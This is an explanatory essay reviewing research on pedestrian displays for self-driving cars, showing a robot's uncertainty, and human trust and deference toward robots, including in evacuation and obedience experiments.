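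A display on one car can mislead pedestrians about traffic in the next lane. In Colley and colleagues' pedestrian scenario, the self-driving car in the near lane stopped and pulsed its light, while ordinary cars in the far lane kept going. The light was accurate, but a pedestrian who took it to mean the whole road was clear would have walked into traffic.

Ye and colleagues had 45 people aged 20 to 28 cross a virtual street in front of two lanes of self-driving cars, all travelling at about 14 km/h, while a headset tracked their eyes. In each trial, the cars in one lane gave way and those in the other did not.

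| Which cars had displays | Average wait before crossing |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 seconds |
| Near lane only | 7.6 to 8.9 seconds |
| Far lane only | 9.1 to 9.5 seconds |
| Both lanes | 13.4 to 15.0 seconds |

Displays in one lane shortened pedestrians' wait, but displays in both lanes made it longer than with none. According to the paper's statistical model, people also found crossing about 10% to 16% more mentally demanding with displays in both lanes than with none. Ye and colleagues conclude that several displays at once overload pedestrians.

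The shorter waits may be more worrying than the longer ones. When both lanes had displays, one lane showed "Walk" or "Braking" and the other "Stop" or "Driving", so people had good reason to hesitate. When only one lane had displays, people decided faster, although half of the traffic still wasn't going to stop and didn't signal this. Ye and colleagues found that people were misled mostly by cars that gave way in the lane they weren't dealing with at that moment. "Misled" here means that someone looked and waited for less time than a threshold based on ordinary crossings, not that a car hit them. Instructions, which produced the quickest decisions, misled people more often than descriptions of the car did.

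The eye-tracking results also need careful interpretation. When no car had a display, people spent 17% of their time before crossing looking at cars in the far lane rather than the near one. This rose to 34% when displays on the far cars described what the cars were doing, and to 27% when the displays gave instructions. Ye and colleagues count this as distraction, because the near lane is the first danger. But pedestrians should also check the far lane before they start to cross, and these percentages don't show whether they did so at the right time.

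Fewer signals might help. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, developed software that lights a display only when the car and the pedestrian don't already seem to agree on who goes first. To guess what the pedestrian will do, it calculates how much she would have to speed up or slow down to reach the car's path at the same moment as the car:

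acceleration = 2 × (*d* − *v* × *T*) ÷ *T*²

Here *d* is her distance from the point where their paths cross, *v* is her walking speed and *T* is the time until the car gets there. Suppose she is 3 metres away and walking at 1.4 metres per second. If the car will arrive in 3 seconds, the result is −0.27 metres per second squared. She would have to slow down to reach the point at the same time as the car, so she will probably cross first. If the car will arrive in 1.5 seconds, the result is +0.8. She would have to speed up sharply to get there when the car does, so she will probably wait.

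Sun and colleagues used 275 real encounters filmed by drones to train a classifier that decides when a car's display should come on, and it was right about 95% of the time. In virtual reality, people crossed more efficiently and were less distracted with this display than with one that came on at a fixed distance, and they were no less safe.

The drawback is that a dark display becomes harder to interpret. It may mean that the car isn't going to stop, or that the software has estimated that the pedestrian already knows the car will stop. The calculation also covers one pedestrian and one car, so on a busy street the software would have to choose which pedestrian's uncertainty to prioritize.

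### Do robotaxis need displays?

Waymo's robotaxis already have such a display on the roof dome. In 2024 the company described using it to show pedestrians in front that the car is giving way, while drivers behind see a pedestrian symbol that explains why the car has stopped. Separate messages avoid one source of confusion, since a driver behind who saw a signal to go might try to overtake. They don't help when two pedestrians are both in front of the car, because both see the same message, and the display gives them no information about the next lane.

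Nobody can infer from a robotaxi's crash record whether its display prevents injuries, because a comparison with human drivers mixes the effect of the display with those of the car's speed, sensors and braking. An operator would have to run the same cars on the same streets, with the display on in some and off in others, and would need a lot of driving to detect a difference. Suppose a fleet without displays injured 20 pedestrians a year, and displays would prevent a quarter of these injuries. With displays on half of the cars, the operator would expect 10 injuries a year in the half without them and 7.5 in the half with them, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The operator could get an answer sooner by counting near misses and emergency braking.

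Supporters of displays can point to the drivers in the deadlocked junction, who got moving sooner, and to the comfort that people consistently report. Comfort has some value of its own, since a pedestrian who is afraid of self-driving cars may avoid a street or take a longer route. Supporters can also argue that people will learn the signals as they meet more of these cars, especially if manufacturers agree on one design.

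Critics argue that pedestrians can already judge what a car will do from its movement. In Nottingham, only one of the 99 people who encountered the car with no display crossed behind it. Sun and colleagues cite a warning by Weber and others that a display may be unnecessary or even harmful where people could misunderstand it. A car that brakes early and stops well short of the crossing gives everyone nearby the same information, whatever language they read.

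The two sides disagree partly because they have different streets in mind. A display adds little at a marked, single-lane crossing where the car brakes clearly. It is more useful at a narrow junction where everyone is creeping forward, because the car's movement is harder to read. The low speeds there also make a misunderstanding less likely to kill someone. A wrong or misread signal could do the most harm on a fast road with several lanes.

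Engineers could wire the light to the brakes, like a front brake light, so that it can't come on while the car holds its speed. The light would then have stayed dark in both of the staged failures. This design would also keep some of the time saved, because in Kaleefathullah and colleagues' experiment, people stepped out earlier than with no light even when the light came on a second after braking began. But the light would still come on when a car brakes briefly for someone else and then drives on, so a pedestrian would still have to check that the car is stopping for her.

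## Do people rely on a robot more sensibly when it shows uncertainty?

A light wired to the brakes shows that a car is slowing down. A display could also show the chance that the car will stop for a particular pedestrian, such as 90%. That figure might lower people's trust in the car, make them like it more for its openness, or help them decide when to cross. Each effect can occur without the others, and only the last makes people safer.

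### The crossing threshold

At the kerb, the rule for relying on a pavement robot becomes a threshold for *p*, the chance that the car yields. If *c* is the cost of waiting and *H* the harm a pedestrian can expect if she steps out and the car doesn't yield, she should cross only when:

*p* > 1 − *c* ÷ *H*

Suppose waiting delays her by 10 seconds. If she steps out in front of a car that doesn't yield, she usually jumps back in time, but one time in 20 the car hits her, and she would give up 1,000 hours to avoid that. *H* is then 50 hours, or 180,000 seconds, and the threshold is 99.994%. If she crosses when *p* is 90%, she saves 10 seconds and takes on an expected loss of five hours.

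The threshold is lower for less dangerous machines. If a bump from a delivery robot is as bad as a one-minute delay, and stepping aside takes two seconds, she should rely on the robot when it is at least 97% likely to give way, so 90% is still too low.

A display makes the pedestrian safer or saves her time only if it changes what she does. To do that, it has to move her estimate of the chance that the car will yield across the threshold for stepping out. Suppose now that stepping out in front of a car that doesn't yield is 1,000 times as bad as waiting, so the threshold is 99.9%. Suppose also that 990 of every 1,000 cars yield. The table compares two invented displays, both perfectly calibrated.

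| Display | What she does | Non-yielding cars she steps in front of | Total loss, counted in waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always waits | 0 | 1,000 |
| None | Always crosses | 10 | 10,000 |
| "99.99%" on 800 cars, "95%" on 200 | Crosses only at 99.99% | 0.08 | 280 |
| "99.8%" on 900 cars, "92%" on 100 | Always waits | 0 | 1,000 |
| "99.8%" on 900 cars, "92%" on 100 | Crosses only at 99.8% | 1.8 | 1,900 |

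The display that can show 99.99% helps a careful pedestrian by identifying 800 cars that she can safely cross in front of. The other display is useless to her, since both of its figures are below her threshold. But 99.8% sounds nearly certain, and if she crosses because of it, she loses almost twice as much as she would with no display. An accurate display can therefore harm a cautious pedestrian, even though the same misjudgement would cut the losses of a careless one, who used to cross in front of every car, from 10,000 to 1,900.

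People may accept much lower confidence levels. *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making* (Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which participants began to trust a system's recommendations once its stated confidence exceeded 75%. That threshold may be sensible when a wrong recommendation would do little harm, but a pedestrian who used it to decide when to cross could step in front of cars that fail to yield almost one time in four.

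### A car that displayed 20%

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe their experiment in *Uncertainty on Display* as the first on showing a self-driving car's uncertainty to pedestrians. They asked 26 people aged 18 to 34 to put on a virtual-reality headset and walk across a two-lane street at night to reach a bus stop. A car with no visible driver came from the right, began to brake 35 metres away, stopped, and projected a green zebra crossing onto the road. Each participant encountered four versions of the car, in varying order, and was given no explanation of the signals.

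| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Screen on the front of the car | "Pedestrian Detected" and "90%", with smooth braking | "Pedestrian Detected" and "20%", with smooth braking |
| Movement | Slowed from 11 to 4 metres per second, sped up to 6, then stopped | Slowed from 11 to 2 metres per second, sped up to 7, then stopped |

In questionnaires after each version, participants rated the screen as easier to notice and more intuitive than the uneven braking. They also felt safer with the screen and trusted the car more. They rated both kinds of signal higher for safety and trust when the signals conveyed high confidence. In interviews, 19 people preferred the screen and seven preferred the movement. Seven participants described the uneven braking as uncertainty or hesitation, but three thought it was a system error, three thought the car was changing its mind, and two were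 confused.

On average, the car with the screen seemed more confident than the car that braked unevenly, even when the screen showed 20%. Luo and colleagues suggest that this was because it braked more steadily. Only the car with the screen braked smoothly, so in the main comparison people may have preferred it for its braking as much as for the text. None of the four versions braked smoothly without showing a confidence figure, so the experiment can't show whether people are better off with the figure than without it.

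The study also can't show whether anyone's trust became better calibrated, because the researchers chose the percentages themselves instead of taking them from a model. The car yielded every time in the test, so its true chance of stopping was the same at "20%" as at "90%". Participants had reason to think it might not stop, since a car had driven past them without braking in the practice session. But when they trusted the "20%" car less, their trust moved further from its actual reliability. Anyone who waited because of that figure would have waited unnecessarily, though the researchers measured only ratings and opinions, not when people stepped into the road.

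One participant said that they would feel safe crossing at 90% and would wait at 20%. If the figure is the chance that the car yields, waiting at 20% is sensible, but crossing at 90% is dangerous. Another said that "even 95% or 85% confidence feels insecure", and some wouldn't cross until the display reached 100%. Their caution suits the danger better, but an accurate display would never reach 100%.

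Twelve people said the information made them feel safer, and ten said it made them feel less safe, in three cases because it made them more aware of the danger. That may be a good result for a car that sometimes fails to stop. Fifteen thought it was worth telling pedestrians about uncertainty, four of them because pedestrians have a right to know. Eight thought it unnecessary, including one who said, "All I need to know is whether I can cross."

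### What the percentage refers to

Participants disagreed about what the number meant, even though the words "Pedestrian Detected" appeared above it. Seven took it as the car's confidence or certainty, six as its accuracy in detecting them, and four as its battery level. One at first thought the screen was an advertisement.

Luo and colleagues meant the figure to cover both the car's confidence that the pedestrian wanted to cross and its confidence in its decision to yield, but a pedestrian should respond differently to each.

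| What "20%" could mean | What it implies for the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| The software is 20% sure that it has detected a person | She may want to make herself more visible |
| The software is 20% sure that she intends to cross | She could step back or make her intention clearer, but the car may stop anyway |
| The car has a 20% chance of stopping | She should wait |
| The battery is at 20% | Nothing |

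A cautious car might brake whenever it estimates more than a 1% chance that someone will step out. At 20% it will almost certainly brake, so a pedestrian who reads that figure as the chance of stopping will be badly wrong. It would be worse for her to treat a 90% probability that the car has detected a person as a 90% chance of stopping, because the car could still misjudge how slippery the road is and fail to stop in time. She needs to know the chance that the car will stop before it reaches her, which the software can't calculate just by detecting her.

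The figure also has to change with the situation. In the experiment it stayed fixed from the moment the car began to brake, so a stationary car could still show 20% next to a projected green crossing. A real system would update its estimate as a pedestrian approached the kerb or looked away. The pedestrian would then have to read a changing number on a moving car, and even with a fixed number, participants found the screen harder to read as the car got closer and the viewing angle widened.

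The software could apply the threshold itself and not show the number. Luo and colleagues describe an earlier design that projects a green crossing when the car is confident that it is safe to cross, and a red one when pedestrians should be careful. This would suit the participant who only wanted to know whether to cross. But the engineers then have to choose one threshold for everybody, including people who need ten seconds to cross and can't jump back. They also have to know that the green crossing is reliable. To show with 95% confidence that it is wrong no more than once in 10,000 times, they would need about 30,000 encounters in which the car showed green and was never wrong.

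### Operators who could take control

The clearest evidence that a confidence display can change behaviour comes from people who operate robots. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) studied operators of a robot whose reliability dropped at various times. The operators could switch between modes that left more or less of the driving to the software. Their pay depended on keeping the robot on the right path, avoiding obstacles, finishing quickly and doing other tasks along the way.

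Yanco's *Designing Robots for Humans* compares 12 operators who had no display of the robot's confidence with 16 who did. The display made no difference to their trust, but it had other effects that a study measuring only trust would have missed. Operators with the display had a better strategy for deciding when to leave control to the robot, but they also had a higher workload and switched between modes more often.

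The groups were small, and operators without the display averaged 37 years old, while those with it averaged 22. Younger people may switch modes more readily, so age could explain some of the difference in behaviour.

Yanco recommends showing feedback only when the robot is failing, since a constant reading takes up attention even when nothing is wrong. This applies even more to pedestrians, who have their own errands to think about. But they may take a blank screen to mean that nothing is wrong, just as people come to rely on a silent alarm.

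The experiment also shows that the timing of a questionnaire matters. When the robot became unreliable early in a run, operators lost trust at the time, but questionnaires given after the run did not show the loss. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, an earlier study by the same group (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), found that people tied their trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance. A pedestrian who crosses safely may likewise give a high trust rating because her own decision turned out well, even if the car nearly failed to stop.

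These operators had practice and a strong reason to watch the display. A passer-by has neither, but her task is simpler because she only has to stay out of the robot's way, not steer it when its confidence drops. A display could help her without conveying a precise level of confidence, as long as she understands the first time she sees it that she should step back.

### Warnings before a failure

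People can also learn which of a robot's movements come before poor performance. *Warning Signals for Poor Performance Improve Human-Robot Interaction*, by van den Brule, Bijlstra and colleagues, describes two experiments on whether people could use such warnings to take preventive action. Some participants learned that a robot's gestures predicted poor performance, while for others the gestures predicted nothing. Bector and colleagues summarise the result as better interaction and more appropriate expectations of the robot.

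Both groups saw gestures, but only one could learn something from them, so the design separates the value of a warning from the appeal of a robot that moves expressively. Bystanders who meet the robot only once would have difficulty learning from its gestures because they haven't seen it fail before.

Bector and colleagues also distinguish a robot's expected poor performance from its uncertainty about what it perceives. If a robot uses one gesture for both, people may learn that something is about to go wrong but not whether to help the robot, correct it or move away.

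People don't have to learn what a spoken warning means. *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2010) tested one in an online survey of 317 people. Participants watched a short video of one of two service robots, then read a story in which a person with a knee injury asked the robot for a can of Coke. In some versions the robot replied, "OK, but it might be hard to identify Coke from other sodas." It then brought a Sprite.

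The mistake had a large effect on ratings when the robot neither gave a warning nor tried to make up for it.

| Rating from 1 to 5 | Robot brought the right drink | Robot brought the wrong drink |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of service | 4.64 | 2.32 |
| Chris's satisfaction | 4.64 | 2.16 |
| Chris's willingness to use the service again | 4.61 | 2.58 |

Forewarning reduced the damage, as did an apology, a free drink or an offer to try again. People who read the warning also judged the task harder for the robot. Lee and colleagues had expected this, because people tend to assume that tasks they find easy, such as telling similar objects apart, are easy for a robot too.

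The warning helped the robot's reputation but didn't help Chris, who got the wrong drink either way and couldn't use the warning to prevent the mistake, for example by describing the can. A warning about a robot's eyesight is more valuable if people can act on it. The survey also didn't include a robot that gave the warning and then brought the right drink. A real robot that usually succeeds would be in that position most of the time, and people might come to find the warning tiresome or ignore it.

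*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study by Batteux and colleagues of messages about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. When people later learned that the vaccines were less effective than they had been told, they lost less trust in the government's representative if the first message had admitted uncertainty. A robot company may likewise protect its reputation by admitting its robot's limits before an accident. People nearby also benefit if the admission leads them to give the robot more room.

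### Deciding with a machine's advice

Schömbs and colleagues studied decisions more directly by having 36 people work beside a robot arm in a mock packing station at a pill factory, where a mishap had supposedly left some pills defective. The robot assessed suspect boxes and showed low, high or 100% confidence. Half of the conditions used an array of icons on a screen, and the other half used hesitant movement. The participant then decided whether each package was ready to ship or needed more testing.

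The signals changed how people made decisions and how transparent they found the robot, but that doesn't mean the decisions became more accurate. Luo and colleagues report that trust in this robot stayed high at every level of confidence, whether it showed its confidence on the screen or through movement. They found the opposite with their car, and suggest that people respond more strongly to displayed confidence when their own safety is at stake.

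A threshold applies to the pills too. Suppose that shipping a defective package is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary test. The participant should then order a test whenever the chance of a defect is above 1%, so she should order one whether the robot is 20% or 100% sure that a box is defective. The exact wording of the signal also matters. Schömbs and colleagues describe it in one place as confidence that a box is defective and in another as confidence in the quality of the box. High confidence would be a reason to hold the package back on the first reading and to ship it on the second.

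Studies of software advice show that people often respond to stated confidence without making better decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions were no more accurate, because they struggled with the same cases as the software and had no better answers of their own. The paper also covers other work in which hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. Rechkemmer and Yin found that a system's stated confidence influenced whether people believed its answers, but the accuracy people had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers.

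The first of these problems is less serious for a pedestrian. Darkness makes it harder for the car to detect her and for her to judge its speed, but she has a good alternative that takes no skill, which is to wait. At the puddle, her abilities complement the robot's, because she can see that the way is clear when its software can't detect this. The observation about accuracy is less encouraging, since someone who meets a robot for the first time has no record of its performance.

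In *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn found that uncertainty displays worked better with guidance on what the system could and couldn't do. The guidance made people more likely to rely on themselves when they were right to, and to some extent improved the joint performance of person and system. A robot could similarly combine a fixed notice that it sees poorly in the dark with a lamp that comes on when its confidence drops. The notice would help people understand why the lamp was on and how to respond. It would have to be very short, however, because a passer-by has less time to take in advice than someone reading at a desk.

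The largest of these experiments suggests that many people will miss the information. In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt showed 606 people a video of an emergency responder asking a chatbot about an incident. Some read beforehand that the chatbot was about 75% correct. Others read this and also saw its more and less certain statements in different colours. The ranges in the table cover two versions of the chatbot, one that used humanlike language and one that used machine-like language.

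| Information about reliability | Trust (1 to 7) | Average estimate of reliability | Spread of estimates (standard deviation) | Stated likelihood of sending in a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.94–4.97 | 68–69% | 24–26 points | 68–69% |
| "About 75% correct" | 4.71–4.73 | 70% | 18–19 points | 65–71% |
| The same, plus colours | 4.77–4.81 | 70–73% | 14–20 points | 67–73% |

Kellij and Kerstholt found that giving people information about a chatbot's reliability had no significant effect on their trust. One reason may be that people who had no information already guessed that the chatbot was right about 69% of the time, so a figure of 75% added little. Another is that only 48% to 63% of those who had received reliability information said afterwards that they had, even though they had been asked to pay attention. The researchers had already excluded people who rushed through the instructions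 or did badly on control questions.

People's estimates varied less when they were given information, which is more promising than the averages. Presumably, some who would have rated the chatbot too highly lowered their estimates, while others raised theirs. Average trust would not show this kind of calibration, because the two changes cancel out. However, people may simply have repeated the number they had read, and their intended actions hardly differed between the groups.

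### Three days of uncertain predictions

A single encounter can't show whether people get used to a display of uncertainty. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, showed 50 people videos of real journeys from a passenger's viewpoint, twice a day for three days. Coloured overlays marked the vehicles and pedestrians that the software had detected. Icons above pedestrians showed whether the software predicted that they would cross, or that its prediction was uncertain. Real neural networks produced the overlays, so viewers saw genuine mistakes, such as outlines that didn't fit and wrong predictions.

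Participants' trust and perceived safety rose over the three days. They had mixed reactions to inconsistent detections and predictions, and wanted to see the car's planned path and be able to intervene. They were watching recordings, so they had no decisions to make. Their growing trust would be an improvement only if they had trusted the car too little at the start. People who see software make mistakes on one uneventful journey after another could also conclude that its mistakes don't matter.

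Earlier studies of displays inside cars disagree about how showing uncertainty affects trust. In the research that Jansen and colleagues review, bars showing reliability reduced trust in one experiment. In another, bars or percentages reduced trust and made people take longer. Humanlike symbols marking the system's limits increased trust and awareness of the situation. Without the systems' actual success rates, we can't tell whether any of these changes were good or bad.

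Passengers can also check some of what the car displays, for example by looking out of the window to see whether it has missed a cyclist. Jansen and colleagues cite a finding by Woide and colleagues that displays of detected vehicles build trust only when people can compare them with the real traffic. A pedestrian who reads "20%" on a bonnet has nothing to compare it with until the car stops or drives on.

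### Trust in the message and trust in its source

Research on how people respond to uncertainty in scientific and other evidence offers some reassurance to any company worried that people will stop trusting it if its robots express uncertainty. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experiments that compared messages with and without uncertainty. It found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the 28 studies individually found none. The result was the same in the seven studies without major design flaws.

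The effect could still depend on the kind of uncertainty, which an average would not show. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined 43 articles and found that admitting to incomplete knowledge made information seem more credible by 0.09 standard deviations. Uncertainty about whether experts agree had a negative effect of 0.12. Both effects are small enough that a company would barely notice them.

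*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* reports four experiments in which people noticed uncertainty and regarded the numbers they were shown as less reliable, by about a third of a standard deviation on average. A numerical range lowered their trust in the numbers by only 0.15 standard deviations. Verbal statements of uncertainty made people feel about twice as much uncertainty as numerical ranges did. This favours figures over vague phrases such as "may not stop", if people understand what the figures refer to.

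These findings apply only partly to robots. Dries and colleagues note that most of the studies used fictitious situations with no real communicator, and that some compared uncertainty with a claim of certainty while others compared it with saying nothing. More importantly, a scientist who gives a range for the unemployment rate is admitting uncertainty about the economy, whereas a car that displays 20% is showing uncertainty about its own perception or decisions. People can therefore find the display honest and the car unreliable. One of Luo and colleagues' participants said that the signals suggested "the system's honesty" but that figures like 20% "make me question the vehicle's actions". If the figure is accurate and refers to the chance of stopping, that participant is right to question the car's actions and should stay on the kerb.

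## Does a humanlike body make people defer to a robot?

People can show *deference* to a robot, which means following its instruction or judgement against their own evidence or better judgement. One worry about humanoids is that people will defer more to a machine with a head, a face and hands than to a box on wheels. Young (2021), in *Danger! This robot may be trying to manipulate you*, warns that humanlike design can make social robots dangerously persuasive.

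Suppose a fire alarm goes off in a shop, and a humanoid points a customer towards a back door although she can see that the front door is open. She might follow it for any of four reasons:

- She assumes that machines know more than she does (machine authority).
- The robot is standing in front of her, so it is harder to ignore than a recorded announcement (physical presence).
- It works for the shop, and staff direct customers in an emergency (an assigned role).
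- It looks like a person (humanlike form).

Only humanlike form would count against humanoids in particular, since the other three could also apply to a delivery robot with a loudspeaker and a company logo. To isolate the effect of form, an experimenter has to change the robot's body while keeping its words, position and job the same, but most experiments on deference changed something else.

### Following a robot through smoke

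In the best-known experiment, described in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided each participant to a room, but did it badly for half of them. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), it led people into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before reaching the right one. While the participant was filling in a survey and reading an article with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Participants who opened the door saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the doorway they had come in through, which had exit signs.

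All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. Variations on the experiment brought the total to 42 volunteers. In one, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down, but participants still followed its directions afterwards. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

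This robot was a brightly coloured machine on wheels, with red LEDs, white arms that served as pointers, and the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. A hidden researcher controlled it. It looked more like a moving sign than a person, so the result is not evidence about humanlike bodies. The researchers suspect that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure, and the label may have helped by giving it an official role. But the main experiment varied only how well the robot had navigated beforehand, so it can't separate the effect of the role from the effects of the robot's presence or a general faith in machines.

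The experiment may also overstate how much people deferred. Smoke filled the corridor they had come through, so some might have chosen the back exit without any robot. A comparison group with an ordinary arrow on the wall would have shown how many people do that. Only 13 people saw the robot navigate badly, so the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to one person in five refusing to follow such a robot.

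In similar later experiments, described in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm during what participants thought was an unrelated study, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. Across several versions, about 95% of the 112 participants followed it. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which 12 of 14 people followed a four-wheeled robot with two signalling arms. The door they had entered through was also a marked exit, and the researchers gave them no reason to prefer either exit.

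These people probably did take a longer route because of the robot, but it led them to a real exit, so following it did them no harm. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* treats the share of people who follow as a measure of both the robot's usefulness and people's trust in it. Whether a rate of 95% is good therefore depends on whether the robot is right. Researchers need failure trials to learn whether people can tell when the robot is wrong. Such trials are rare because convincing mock emergencies are hard to stage safely and hard to get past an ethics board (Holbrook, 2023).

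Circumstances are easier to vary in a simulation. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner (2020) had 480 people move through a virtual office online, about 60 in each of eight conditions. A robot either led them towards an exit or stood still and pointed to the next robot along the route. The study also varied whether the robot had earlier taken them to a meeting room by a pointless detour, and whether a computer-generated crowd ran the other way when the emergency began, each of which happened in half of the conditions.

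| Share who followed the robot | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Robot led the way, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Robot led the way, earlier mistake | 60% | 12% |
| Robot stood and pointed, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Robot stood and pointed, earlier mistake | 19% | 3% |

The robot had the same two-armed body in every condition, but the share of people who followed it ranged from 2% to 75%. Whether they followed it depended heavily on what other people did and whether the robot went with them. In the shop, a customer who sees everyone else leaving by the front door would probably ignore a humanoid pointing to the back.

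In the online study, an earlier mistake by the robot also made people less willing to follow it, especially when they could follow a crowd instead, but it made no visible difference in the real corridor with smoke. The online participants were in no danger and earned three dollars whatever they did, so they were free to consider the robot's record. However, *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports that people in virtual reality chose between a robot's distant exit and closer ones much as people in a real building did, so simulations aren't always misleading.

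### Advice in a simulated drone strike

A robot in the room may be harder to refuse than one on a screen. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which a robot suggested odd actions, such as throwing books into the rubbish. People were more likely to comply when the robot was physically present than when it appeared on a screen. The experiment tested the effect of the robot's presence and did not compare different kinds of body. Complying was not necessarily bad judgement, since someone in a laboratory can reasonably assume that the researchers want the books thrown away or will take them out again later.

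Holbrook and colleagues tested the effect of physical presence in a task with much higher imagined stakes. They told 135 participants that they were directing armed drones and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as an enemy or an ally. After a robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

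The robot's opinion was random, so it disagreed half the time whether or not the participant was right. When it disagreed, people changed their answer in 58% of cases. They were right 72% of the time at first, but only 54% of the time after the robot disagreed. The robot was either a life-sized humanoid called RoboThespian or an animated version of it on a screen, and the physical robot had no more influence than the animation.

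Holbrook and colleagues then varied the adviser's form, in an online experiment with 423 people.

| Adviser | People | Changed their answer when it disagreed | Rated intelligence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid that spoke, gestured and reacted to their choices | 146 | 67.9% | 4.00 |
| Motionless machine with a camera that spoke in the same way | 139 | 68.9% | 4.17 |
| The same machine, giving its opinions as text | 138 | 65.1% | 3.97 |

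People deferred about equally often to the first two advisers, which said the same kinds of things but had different bodies. The machine that talked had slightly more influence than the machine that showed text. The paper reports "modestly greater trust" in the most humanlike adviser than in the least humanlike one, but these two also differed in conversation, and the table suggests that conversation made the difference. All three advisers made people's answers much less accurate. People were right 65% of the time before hearing from an adviser, but only 41% of the time after a disagreement, which is worse than chance.

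It would be wrong to call this obedience. In the first experiment, the robot described itself as fallible and stressed that the decision was up to the participant. Whether changing one's answer is sensible depends on how good the adviser is. If *q* is the chance that the participant is right and *r* the chance that the robot is right, and their mistakes are independent, then after a disagreement:

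chance that the participant is right = *q*(1 − *r*) ÷ (*q*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *q*))

With *q* at 65% and a robot that guesses (*r* = 50%), she is still 65% likely to be right and should keep her answer. If the robot were right 80% of the time, she would be only 32% likely to be right and should change it. She should switch whenever the robot is more accurate than she is. Participants in the online experiment believed the robot was more accurate, rating its ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Nobody told them during the task whether any answer was right. In both experiments, people who considered the robot more intelligent were also more likely to change their answer.

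So these people misjudged what the machine could do, and then acted reasonably on that mistake. The robot's admission that it was fallible didn't prevent this. The admission may have reduced the effect, but there is no way to tell because every participant in the first experiment heard it. A general statement such as "I can make mistakes" also didn't help them decide which of the robot's opinions to reject.

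### Robots in charge

Obedience experiments give the robot authority, usually as the experimenter. In 2013, Cormier and colleagues asked volunteers to rename hundreds of computer files by hand. When volunteers wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them to continue. The experimenter was either a 27-year-old man or a Nao, a humanoid robot that Discover describes as 58 centimetres tall. Vice reports that 86% kept working for the man and 46% for the robot.

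In *Please continue, we need more data* (2016), Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues followed this up with different kinds of robots. About half of the participants continued a tedious task for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body, or of whether people thought it was autonomous or remotely controlled. They suggest that the robot's perceived authority may matter more.

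Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) also compared a humanoid supervisor with a human one. Obedience was 63% under the robot and 75% under the human, and participants worked more slowly for the robot.

The same group had a humanoid give orders in a version of Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving electric shocks to another person. Ethical rules now limit the procedure to ten buttons, up to a supposed 150 volts, according to Science in Poland. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) reports that 90% pressed all ten buttons for the robot, the same share as for a human experimenter. This shows that people will follow a robot's order to do something apparently cruel. But because nearly everyone obeyed both the robot and the human, the experiment was unlikely to detect an effect of the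 robot's appearance.

These studies offer some support for the worry that a humanlike body makes people defer to a robot. Two of the three comparisons found that people obeyed a human experimenter more than a robot, so obedience might rise towards the human level if robots become more like people. However, a man in a lab coat also differs from a knee-high robot with a high-pitched voice in other ways. He is bigger, people recognise his position, and refusing him is socially awkward, while refusing a small robot may not be.

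A position of authority can also backfire. In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) had Pepper, a robot with a humanlike head, torso and arms, try to change people's answers in difficult attention and memory tasks. They varied Pepper's role but not its body. For half of the participants, Pepper ran the experiment alone, invited them in and told them to sit down. For the rest, Saunderson ran the experiment and introduced Pepper as a helper.

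Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that, among the 32 participants, Pepper was about 60% persuasive with both men and women when it acted as a helper. When it was in charge, it persuaded around 25% of the men and 45% of the women. The University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* suggests that men may see an authoritative robot as a threat to their status or autonomy. If the sexes were evenly divided, each condition had only about eight men and eight women, so the difference between the sexes could easily be due to chance.

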